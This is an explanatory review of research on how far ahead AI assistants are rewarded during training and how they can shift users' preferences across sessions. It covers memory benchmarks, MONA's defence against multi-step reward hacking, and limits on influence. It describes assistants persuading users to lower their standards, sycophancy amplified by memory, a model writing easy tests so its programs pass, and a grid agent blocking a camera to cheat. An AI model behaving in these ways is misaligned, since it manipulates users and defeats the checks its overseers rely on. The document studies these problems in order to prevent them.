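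The researchers surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks to find out how often such changes happen. Participants named a new experience they had planned and six preferences it might affect, then rated those preferences before and after it. After 17.5% of the events, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Participants chose preferences they expected to be affected, so the rate for preferences in general is probably lower.

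In the main test of 25 models, the best, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. All 25 did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but by only 2.7 points on average. The outdated preference accounted for 29.2% of their wrong answers, compared with 25% if they had spread their errors evenly. Most of their difficulty was therefore not specific to changed preferences. The scores are also low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had all answered wrongly without seeing the history.

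A follow-up with two newer models distinguishes remembering a preference from updating it. On 200 questions about changed preferences, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% with the full history and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5%. Given only the relevant conversations, they scored 27.0% and 58.0%, so difficulty finding the right passage doesn't explain the errors. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised those scores by 22 and 11 points. People seem to be better at inferring the change. Three annotators read the old preference and the user's account of the event, and on 52 of 60 questions a majority chose the intended new preference.

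Memory systems didn't solve the problem either. When the two models were told to write notes that recorded changed preferences, and then answered from those notes, their scores fell to 21.5% and 42.0%. Searching the history for passages similar to the question also did worse than reading all of it, because a conversation about a new job may not mention how someone likes to receive advice.

A short training horizon explains only part of this. An assistant can read six months of history even if its reward stops at the next reply. Asking the user whether she still likes Socratic discussion could also be rewarded within the session, since her answer would supply the missing sentence. But a reward that stops at the end of the session doesn't encourage the assistant to keep its notes up to date for later ones.

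HorizonBench also treats the user's current preference as correct, whatever caused it to change. That is sensible in the test, where life events cause every change. With real users, the benchmark would have the same weakness as Jin and colleagues' personas and would reward an assistant for satisfying preferences that an assistant had created.

### Changes that no single session shows

In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that methods built for single sessions make two assumptions that fail over months. The first is that the user has a definite goal. Over many sessions, people bring different tasks, some with no clear end, and their larger aims change too. The second is that the user's personality and values stay fixed. A reward for reaching the goal a user stated in January could, by June, favour work the user no longer wants.

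They also point out that the time between messages carries information. Someone who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may be curious about the subject, while the same ten mentions over ten weekly sessions may be a sign of growing risk. The amount of text is similar, so an assistant that measures time by the length of the conversation could miss the difference. A rater who sees one session at a time could miss it too, and give the tenth weekly reply the same score as the first.

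According to Mitchell and colleagues, reinforcement learning for language models accounts only for immediate preferences and doesn't penalise their slow decline. They want developers to measure how users change over long periods and use the results in training, as rewards or constraints.

The choice between rewards and constraints matters for the proposal to end the training horizon at the session. Rewarding the assistant for how users are doing months later would extend the horizon by months, and the assistant could earn the reward by improving users' lives or by changing how users describe their lives. A constraint could be narrower. Under the compromise of using long-term measures only to reject harmful versions, for example, a developer might discard any version of the assistant whose users became lonelier than a comparison group.

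Either approach needs measurements that are hard to get. Mitchell and colleagues note that controlled trials usually last only weeks, that participants drop out, and that people may behave differently when they know researchers are reading their conversations. Companies hold most of the natural long-term data, which can't by itself show that a chatbot caused a change. Simulated users avoid these problems but drift into unrealistic stories over the simulated months.

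### Do short horizons themselves harm well-being?

A short training horizon can be a safeguard, but Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, think it also causes harm when people want help with relationships, hard decisions or long-term goals. Raters in a single session tend to prefer replies that comfort them and agree with them, so training on their judgements teaches a model to please people.

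In one example, a user keeps asking what to make of someone's mixed romantic signals, and the assistant replies that the other person is probably just busy. That answer is fine once, but repeated over weeks it can delay an honest look at the situation. Comparisons of single replies would never penalize it for this. A good mentor or therapist would eventually say something less welcome.

Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for long-term well-being. The user would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them. They still consider immediate preference a reasonable objective for coding, summarising and similar work. That objective would suit most of Maya's requests, but not the health habit and perhaps not the tutoring.

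Their case draws on several studies. Models endorse questionable accounts of a situation far more often than people do. Users readily follow personal advice from AI, but their well-being doesn't improve. Flattering models make people more dependent and less inclined to act for others' benefit. These findings are good reasons to worry about assistants that aim to please, but none of them isolates the effect of the training horizon. An assistant trained on approval differs from a good coach both in what it is rewarded for and in how far ahead the rewarded outcomes can be.

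The paper's account of the causes gives a reason to separate the two. Besides ratings of the next reply, it blames companies' user-retention targets, which look across sessions. If training had scored the replies about mixed signals by whether the user was still active a month later, reassurance might have scored even higher, because someone who never settles the doubt has a reason to keep asking. A longer horizon would have helped only if users grew tired of the reassurance and left, as they do with clickbait.

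Researchers can also change what the reward measures and keep the horizon short. Of the paper's three training signals, the one that needs the fewest resources does this. It scores a single reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user live with uncertainty or offering sympathy without endorsing the user's version of events. Researchers would first have to check that these features predict better outcomes. The reward could then be based on a single turn.

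The other two signals cover a longer horizon. One uses a model to forecast, from the first part of a conversation, how it will turn out, and adds that forecast to the reward. The other, which takes the most resources of all the signals, compares whole conversations by their results and prefers those that leave people with less regret or greater clarity.

A reward based on later regret would have the same weakness as Carroll and colleagues' final reward objective, because people would report regret according to preferences the assistant may have changed. An assistant could reduce regret by helping someone choose well or by persuading them to expect less. The life-satisfaction questionnaires that Anderson and colleagues recommend for evaluation would have the same problem if a developer trained on them. A record of how often someone exercised would be harder to distort through persuasion, but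 it covers only a small part of a good life.

Anderson and colleagues argue that a company wouldn't be imposing its own idea of well-being, because users would opt in, see brief reasons when the assistant disagreed with them, and remain free to overrule it. They answer the objection that follow-up questions would be noisy and intrusive by saying that engagement and retention already affect people's lives and nobody audits them. The first reply is partly convincing. Diana, the tired user in Carroll and colleagues' example, could choose a coach in advance, on a day when she had the energy to exercise. That choice would justify the nudges better than her approval after they had changed her. But she would have agreed only to be challenged about exercise, not to every change that a coach might bring about.

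A direct test would compare assistants that differ only in training horizon, and others that differ only in the measure they are trained on. The trials described by Mitchell and colleagues last three to twelve weeks, and none makes this comparison. The evidence that approval is a poor measure of help in personal matters is therefore stronger than the evidence that the horizon is too short.

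## Can an assistant improve across sessions without being rewarded across them?

PEARL's training credited the calendar assistant's early notes for good decisions much later in the simulated year. With a real user, the same credit would also reward persuasion that makes later sessions easier. A developer who wants only the improvement could choose something between a hard cut-off and a long horizon. Training could reward the assistant for good notes as soon as a session ends. It could reward each reply for how useful a judge expects it to be later, regardless of what actually happens. Or it could count later sessions but limit how far the assistant may change the user's preferences.

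### Rewarding notes when the session ends

*MULTISESSIONCOLLAB* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which an assistant works with 100 simulated users. Each user has a persona and three preferences about how the assistant should behave, such as keeping replies to three sentences or offering several options with their trade-offs. Each user brings 20 problems from each of five question sets, which cover maths, logic, medicine and general knowledge. Each session covers one problem, so there are 10,000 sessions per assistant.

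Only the user can see the problem, so the assistant has to ask about it. The user keeps a draft answer that the assistant can't see, and updates it only when a reply is helpful and fits the user's preferences. When a reply goes against a preference, the user ignores its content and tells the assistant what to change.

After each session, the assistant reflects on the conversation and updates its notes on what the user prefers. The notes go into its context at the start of the next session, and at each turn a language model picks out the ones that bear on the current request. Training rewards the reflection and leaves the replies alone:

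R(r, ε) = R_coverage(r, ε) + R_format(r)

Here r is the reflection, and ε is the set of messages in which the user has just enforced a preference. For the coverage reward, another language model judges how completely the reflection records those preferences and whether it invents any. The format reward is for a properly laid-out answer. If Maya had told the assistant to leave out introductions and put figures in a table, a reflection that recorded both requests would get a higher coverage reward than one that recorded only the table.

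The judge can score the note using only the session that has just ended. The assistant is therefore rewarded for writing a note, whereas the session cut-off alone rewards it only for using one. Friday's ratings don't affect this reward, so the assistant gets nothing for having persuaded Maya on Monday. The reward does depend on a forecast that a record of the user's preferences will be useful, but the researchers made that forecast in advance.

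The table shows the percentage of problems for which the user ended up with the right answer.

| Model | No memory | Memory | Memory and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 36.21 | 35.18 | 39.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.04 | 35.51 | 36.75 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.35 | 45.47 | Not trained |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41.78 | 46.38 | Not trained |

Memory alone lowered the success of Qwen-2.5-7B by 1.03 percentage points. After training, the same model did 3.43 points better than it had without memory, and users had to correct it 2.01 times per session instead of 2.67. Mehri and colleagues conclude that the value of memory depends largely on the quality of the reflections. But in training, the model first imitated reflections from Llama-3.3-70B, which is about ten times larger, and then learned from the reward. They give no result for the first step alone, so the reward's own contribution is unknown.

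Good notes can evidently hold most of what an assistant needs. Llama-3.3-70B did as well with its own notes as when the researchers told it each user's preferences (46.4% and 46.3% on average). On the medical questions, it did worse with the full record of earlier sessions, which was about 100 times as long as the notes, than with no memory. The number of corrections fell fastest over the first five sessions.

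The benchmark probably exaggerates how much preferences affect the result. When the simulated users had no preferences about the assistant's behaviour, Llama-3.3-70B helped them solve 62.3% of the problems. Adding preferences cut this by about 20 points, and memory recovered fewer than five of them. Much of the loss comes from the rule that a simulated user can't make any progress from a reply that breaks a preference, so a correct explanation in four sentences doesn't help a user who wants three. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge that real people can often use such a reply, and say they chose the rule to isolate how well the assistant follows preferences.

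The simulated users' preferences also never change, so no note goes out of date and the assistant cannot influence the preferences it records. Memora, the benchmark in *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), has simulated users whose preferences do change, for example by gradually losing interest in a favourite director. It covers up to three months and almost 2,000 sessions per user. Nobody seems to have tested the reward for reflections with users like these.

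### Nineteen people with a note-taking assistant

Mehri and colleagues also recruited 19 university volunteers with backgrounds in computer science and electrical engineering. Each completed three sessions in a row under four conditions: coding alone, or a mixture of writing, maths and coding, each with and without memory. The table shows their average satisfaction on a five-point scale.

| Condition | First session | Third session |
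|---|---|---|
| Coding with memory | 3.42 | 3.89 |
| Coding without memory | 3.79 | 2.63 |
| Mixed tasks with memory | 3.63 | 4.26 |
| Mixed tasks without memory | 3.37 | 2.53 |

Memory raised satisfaction, but more of the final difference between the two versions came from people growing tired of the assistant without it. The study's design encouraged this, because the researchers assigned most of the preferences and told participants to make the assistant follow them. Anyone using the version without memory had to repeat the same instructions three times. All twelve sessions together took about an hour and a half, so the notes had to last for minutes rather than weeks. Participants also found that restating a preference worked better than relying on the notes.

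### Does memory give the assistant a means of influence?

If reward stops at the end of the session, the assistant has no reason to prepare Maya for Friday, but memory can make it easier to influence her today. Suppose persuading her causes an initial loss of 0.3, which notes on the arguments that convinced her before reduce to 0.1. With a gain of 0.02 at each later turn, persuasion becomes worthwhile at a horizon of seven turns instead of 17. Monday's session, with three turns left, is still too short, but training over the whole report would now reward persuasion, with a net gain of 0.08.

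Memory also gives the assistant a record of the user's beliefs to agree with, and agreement is rewarded in the same turn. *PersistBench* (2026) defines memory-induced sycophancy as letting a user's stored beliefs sway an answer that should be neutral. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that five models, tested with three memory systems, were more sycophantic when they used memory than when they read the plain chat history. Extracting notes from the conversation accounted for a substantial part of the increase. This may be because a short note keeps the user's mistaken belief but drops the discussion around it. However, the effect varies by model. According to *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), memory profiles did not increase sycophancy in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because that model is poor at building them.

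The assistant can also create the problem itself. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) describes an assistant that accepts a user's claim, writes it into the user's profile and relies on it in a later chat that has no access to the original conversation. If the claim is wrong, an error that would have ended with the session becomes a premise for later ones, even if training never rewards the assistant across sessions.

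The coverage reward protects against part of this, because the judge marks down invented preferences. The assistant cannot earn reward by noting that Maya likes short reports if she has never asked for one. But if it has talked her into wanting short reports and she then asks for one, an accurate note preserves the preference it created. A developer could limit the damage by recording how each preference arose and letting Maya read and delete the notes.

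Coverage also doesn't show which notes turn out to be useful. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) instead trains a model to read a long history in pieces, update its notes eight times and then answer a question, with every update sharing the reward for the answer. This is safe because the history is already written, so the notes cannot change the user. With a live user, the notes would shape later replies and those replies could shape the user, so training would again reward influence across sessions.

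### Rewarding a forecast and ignoring the outcome

Notes carry information from one session to the next, but they don't provide a reward for a sound outline or a patient explanation whose benefits come later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to reward such work immediately. Its method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, trains the assistant to maximise only the immediate reward for each step. That reward includes a score from an overseer, either a person or another model, for the step's expected future usefulness.

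Instead of the whole return, MONA maximises only

r_MONA(t) = r_I(t) + r_A(t)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the approval, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved later prospects. The approval must not depend on what happens next. If Maya's assistant proposes an outline on Monday, the overseer judges that day whether it will make the chapters easier to write, and Wednesday's results don't change the reward for it.

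The purpose is to prevent what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want, and it is multi-step if it requires at least two steps. Accepting a lower reward to persuade Maya and then collecting higher ratings is an example.

Their Theorem 3.1 states which things each kind of learner has an incentive to control when it acts at step i:

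- With ordinary reinforcement learning, it has an incentive to control the state and reward at step i and at every later step.
- With MONA, it has an incentive to control the state, the immediate reward and the approval at step i, but no later state or reward.

The proof uses the 2021 result by Everitt and others to trace causal paths from a decision to the rewards that count towards it. In ordinary training, one path runs from Monday's reply through Maya's changed tastes to Friday's rating. MONA excludes this path because it doesn't count Friday's rating towards Monday's reply. Another path still runs from the reply through the overseer's opinion to the overseer's approval. If Maya is the overseer, the assistant gains by convincing her that its reply will be useful, so it would be safer for someone outside the conversation to give the approval.

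### The assistant that wrote its own tests

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the correct output, and another language model scored whether the tests were valid and correct. It then wrote a program, which earned reward for passing those tests.

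Nobody scored how thoroughly the tests covered the problem, so the model could make its second step easier by writing tests that were correct but too simple. For example, one problem is to write a program that checks whether a triangle has at least two equal sides. If every test uses such a triangle, a program that always answers "True" passes.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the test-writing step also earned credit for the program's success. The model learned to write easy tests and got a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA used the same scores but gave the test-writing step credit only for the quality of the tests. The measured reward was lower, but the programs did better on the separate tests. The researchers ran each method ten times.

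Writing easy tests is a fair analogy for making Maya easier to please, since both lower the standard that later work has to meet. The overseer also didn't need to notice the trick, because it never checked coverage under either method. But the task has only two steps and involves no person whose preferences could change, and the researchers had told the model to write incorrect programs at the start so that training had something to improve.

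### Approving a question and a nudge

MONA's effect on Maya's assistant depends on what the overseer is told to forecast. The table uses the original figures, with 100 turns after the reply, and shows the total reward at turn 2 under two possible instructions to an overseer who forecasts accurately. In each sum, the first number is the immediate loss and the second is the approval.

| Reply | Approval for Maya's later ratings | Approval for helping with the report she set out to write |
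|---|---|---|
| Asking who the readers are | −0.4 + 0.9 = 0.5 | −0.4 + 0.9 = 0.5 |
| Persuading her to want less | −0.3 + 2.0 = 1.7 | −0.3 + 0 = −0.3 |

If the overseer's approval accurately forecasts future ratings, it can restore the incentive to persuade users. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future reward under the best possible policy, MONA finds a policy that is also optimal for ordinary long-horizon training. They offer this as proof that MONA can perform well, but when the reward favours persuasion, it also means that MONA would find a persuasive policy. The approval therefore has to measure usefulness as the overseer understands it, rather than forecast ratings.

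With the better instruction, the overseer's forecast doesn't have to be precise. The question earns a net reward as long as the overseer expects a benefit of more than 0.4, which is less than half the true benefit. Persuasion earns a net reward only if the overseer mistakenly credits it with a benefit of more than 0.3.

Approval can also distinguish between actions that no cut-off could separate, such as asking how Maya wants her sources cited and persuading her to leave them out. A judge who expected ten sessions could credit the question with its net saving of three minutes on the day the assistant asked it, but refuse to credit the persuasion because residents need the sources. In tutoring, a pupil's understanding and a preference for ready-made answers develop over the same weeks, but an experienced teacher could judge at once whether a hint would help the pupil more than the solution.

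A nudge is harder to judge than a question. Diana, the tired user on her sofa, gives an exercise nudge the same scores as Bob gives a conspiracy theory. An overseer could approve the nudge and reject the conspiracy theory, but only by deciding that one change is good for a person and the other is not. The overseer could reasonably be told to approve a nudge towards a goal Diana had already chosen, provided that the assistant gives honest reasons and she can easily refuse. This makes the overseer's values part of the training, which is a strength if they are sound and open to inspection. Otherwise, the problem moves to the overseer's values.

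### Where approval falls short

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a single step, such as sycophancy. If an overseer prefers replies that match the user's beliefs, training will produce such replies. A developer who treated a whole session as one step would have the same problem with any reward hacking the assistant could complete within a session, including to make a sale. They advise making the step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

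MONA will probably also reduce performance somewhat, because the assistant cannot learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a brilliant move that leading players at first took for a blunder, and an overseer would probably have marked it down. An assistant might likewise find an unusual way to teach fractions that no teacher would have approved in advance. Largely for this reason, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought developers could still detect and correct.

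MONA doesn't guarantee good behaviour. It removes a reward for long-term schemes, but a model may still get goals from elsewhere in its training, or learn the first step of a scheme because that step earns approval by itself. A shorter horizon also doesn't always lower the return. The MONA paper includes a small decision problem in which looking one step ahead happens to give the best long-run result and looking two steps ahead gives the worst.

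The source of the approval matters most. Farquhar and colleagues rank several sources by safety. An overseer who imagines finishing the task alone is very safe but restrictive. The least safe is an overseer who watches the real outcome and rewards it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Simulating the outcome with the assistant itself is close to the unsafe end. CollabLLM scores replies this way, and it avoids rewarding preference shaping only because its simulated user has a fixed goal. With a more realistic simulated user, it might reward preference shaping.

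A developer would also need a cheap substitute for human overseers. Heath (2026) tried one in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using a small grid game from the original research in which a program should push one box into a hole but can block a camera to score twice. With ordinary training, the program cheated in 91.5% of runs. With ideal approval, it never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. When a learned model supplied the approval, the best version also never cheated but did the task only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low success rate to too little training, which is plausible because that version had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Since the program seldom managed even the intended task, its lack of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

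A session cut-off can also be combined with approval. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version that counts real rewards for a fixed number of steps and then adds the overseer's approval. For Maya, training would count all rewards up to Monday evening and add the overseer's judgement of how well the outline would serve her later. This approval is much like the forecasts that can bring later sessions back into training, except that it comes from judging the work rather than from records of what users went on to do.

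### Limiting how far preferences may move

An overseer who sees one reply at a time could approve a hundred small nudges that together change someone a great deal. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limiting the total. Their rule, bounded influence, compares the user's preferences under the assistant's policy π with the preferences the same user would have under a baseline policy π₀:

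Δ(t) = d( E[θ_t | π], E[θ_t | π₀] )

Here θ_t stands for the user's preferences at time t, E is the expected value, and d is a measure of distance. A policy is acceptable only if it meets two conditions:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t

B limits the total influence over the whole period, and δ_max limits the influence at each step. Within these limits, training could use a horizon of months and so reward the assistant for notes, outlines and lasting skills.

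Suppose a scale from 0 to 1 measures Maya's preference for short reports, and the assistant moves her from 0.2 to 0.3 while the baseline leaves her at 0.2. The distance is 0.1, which is acceptable at any one turn if δ_max = 0.15. But if the change lasts, it adds 0.1 to the sum at every turn. With B = 1, the budget runs out after ten turns, even if the assistant does nothing more to influence her. The assistant could stay within the budget by changing her back, which would be odd if she had good reasons for her new preference.

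The cap is also flawed. Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits the distance from the baseline. An assistant could therefore move Maya by the full 0.15 in a single turn. To limit speed, the rule would have to compare her position at each turn with her position at the previous one.

The formula compares expected values, so it can also miss changes that cancel out on average. If an assistant were equally likely to move Maya's taste up or down by 0.1, the expected change would be zero. The budget also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. If explaining flood risk and lowering Maya's standards used equal amounts of it, an assistant with a long horizon would choose whichever raised her later ratings more.

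Kanwal and Tran combine this limit with other conditions to address some of these gaps. One forbids the assistant from increasing factual errors in beliefs that shape a user's preferences, which would rule out exaggerating the bad weather in New York to avoid making a booking. Another requires the user to endorse the whole course of events at the end. That condition is less reliable, because the assistant may have shaped the person who endorses it. Kanwal and Tran present a mathematical sketch with no experiments, and they leave others to choose the distance measure, the limits and the baseline.

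### What should the baseline be?

Whether an assistant looks good or bad can depend on the baseline it is compared with. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education. Suppose a pupil's willingness to work through problems alone starts at 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. After a term, it would still be 0.4 without help but 0.7 with a good tutor. These figures are invented to compare three assistants.

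| What the assistant does | Willingness after a term | Distance from no help | Distance from a good tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands over answers | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Teaches well | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |

With a cap of 0.25, the no-help baseline lets the assistant hand over answers but not teach well. The tutor baseline allows only good teaching, and even doing nothing exceeds the cap. Kanwal and Tran add that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when someone is already on a harmful path, as with addiction. Choosing a baseline therefore means deciding how a person ought to develop, which a developer cannot settle by measurement.

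### The risk that the assistant does nothing useful

Carroll and colleagues proposed two stricter rules in their 2024 paper on changing preferences, both with inaction as the baseline. Their constrained real-time reward objective lets the system maximise the user's ratings at each moment, but only if it leaves the course of the user's preferences as it would have been under inaction:

maximise U_RT, subject to P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_noop)

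This resembles an influence budget of zero, and because it compares whole probability distributions, changes in opposite directions cannot cancel out. It also rules out welcome changes. For example, if asking Maya about her readers made her reconsider the report's purpose, the question would break the rule. In most of the paper's examples, inaction is the only optimal policy under the objective.

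The other rule, ParetoUD, permits influence that every version of the person would accept. A policy π is unambiguously desirable (the "UD" in the name) if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

where EU_θ(π) is the total score that the person in cognitive state θ would expect to give the policy. Among the policies that pass, the rule selects one that is Pareto efficient, which means that no other passing policy is better for one version of the person without being worse for another.

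When applied to Bob over three steps, the rule rejects conspiracy theories. Natural Bob would score them at −300 in total and inaction at 30, and his objection is enough to rule them out, even though influenced Bob would score them at 300. Any mixture that includes a conspiracy theory also fails, so inaction is the only choice left. Diana has the same scores, so the rule also forbids the exercise nudges.

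Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in many real cases. Carroll and colleagues concede that it may be too conservative, but reply that if no action is unambiguously good, developers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all. That reply is fair for a conspiracy recommender but less convincing for a tutor or a health coach, because people go to both in order to change, and their earlier reluctance could rule out the help.

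But the rule can be too permissive when the assistant is useful. Suppose two versions of Maya, one who wants a full report and one who wants a short one, would score the possible results as follows.

| What the assistant does | Maya who wants a full report | Maya who wants a short report |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Helps to write a full report | 10 | 8 |
| Persuades her and writes a short report | 6 | 12 |

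Both versions of Maya would rather have either kind of help than none, and neither kind is better for both versions. ParetoUD therefore accepts persuading her to lower her standards as readily as helping with the full report. Persuasion passes because it is compared with having no assistant, which is much worse. If the baseline were ordinary help with the report she asked for, ParetoUD would reject persuasion, because the Maya who wants a full report would score it at 6 instead of 10. For an assistant that people already rely on, ordinary help is probably a better baseline than no help.

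### Measuring the change

All these limits require a developer to estimate what users want now and what they would have wanted otherwise, as did the penalty on changing tastes in simulated recommender systems. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that developers could also act on such measurements while an assistant is in use, by changing its instructions or adding safeguards once a measurement reaches a warning level. That would restrict influence without adding anything to the reward.

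A comparison group can supply the baseline for a population, and Velez and colleagues used one to detect a very small average shift in people's views. But it can't show how Maya herself would have turned out without the assistant, and an average can hide a small group who have changed a great deal. If an assistant moved 2% of its users by a full standard deviation and left the rest alone, the average would shift by only 0.02 standard deviations. Williams and colleagues found that an assistant could learn to single out a group of that size.
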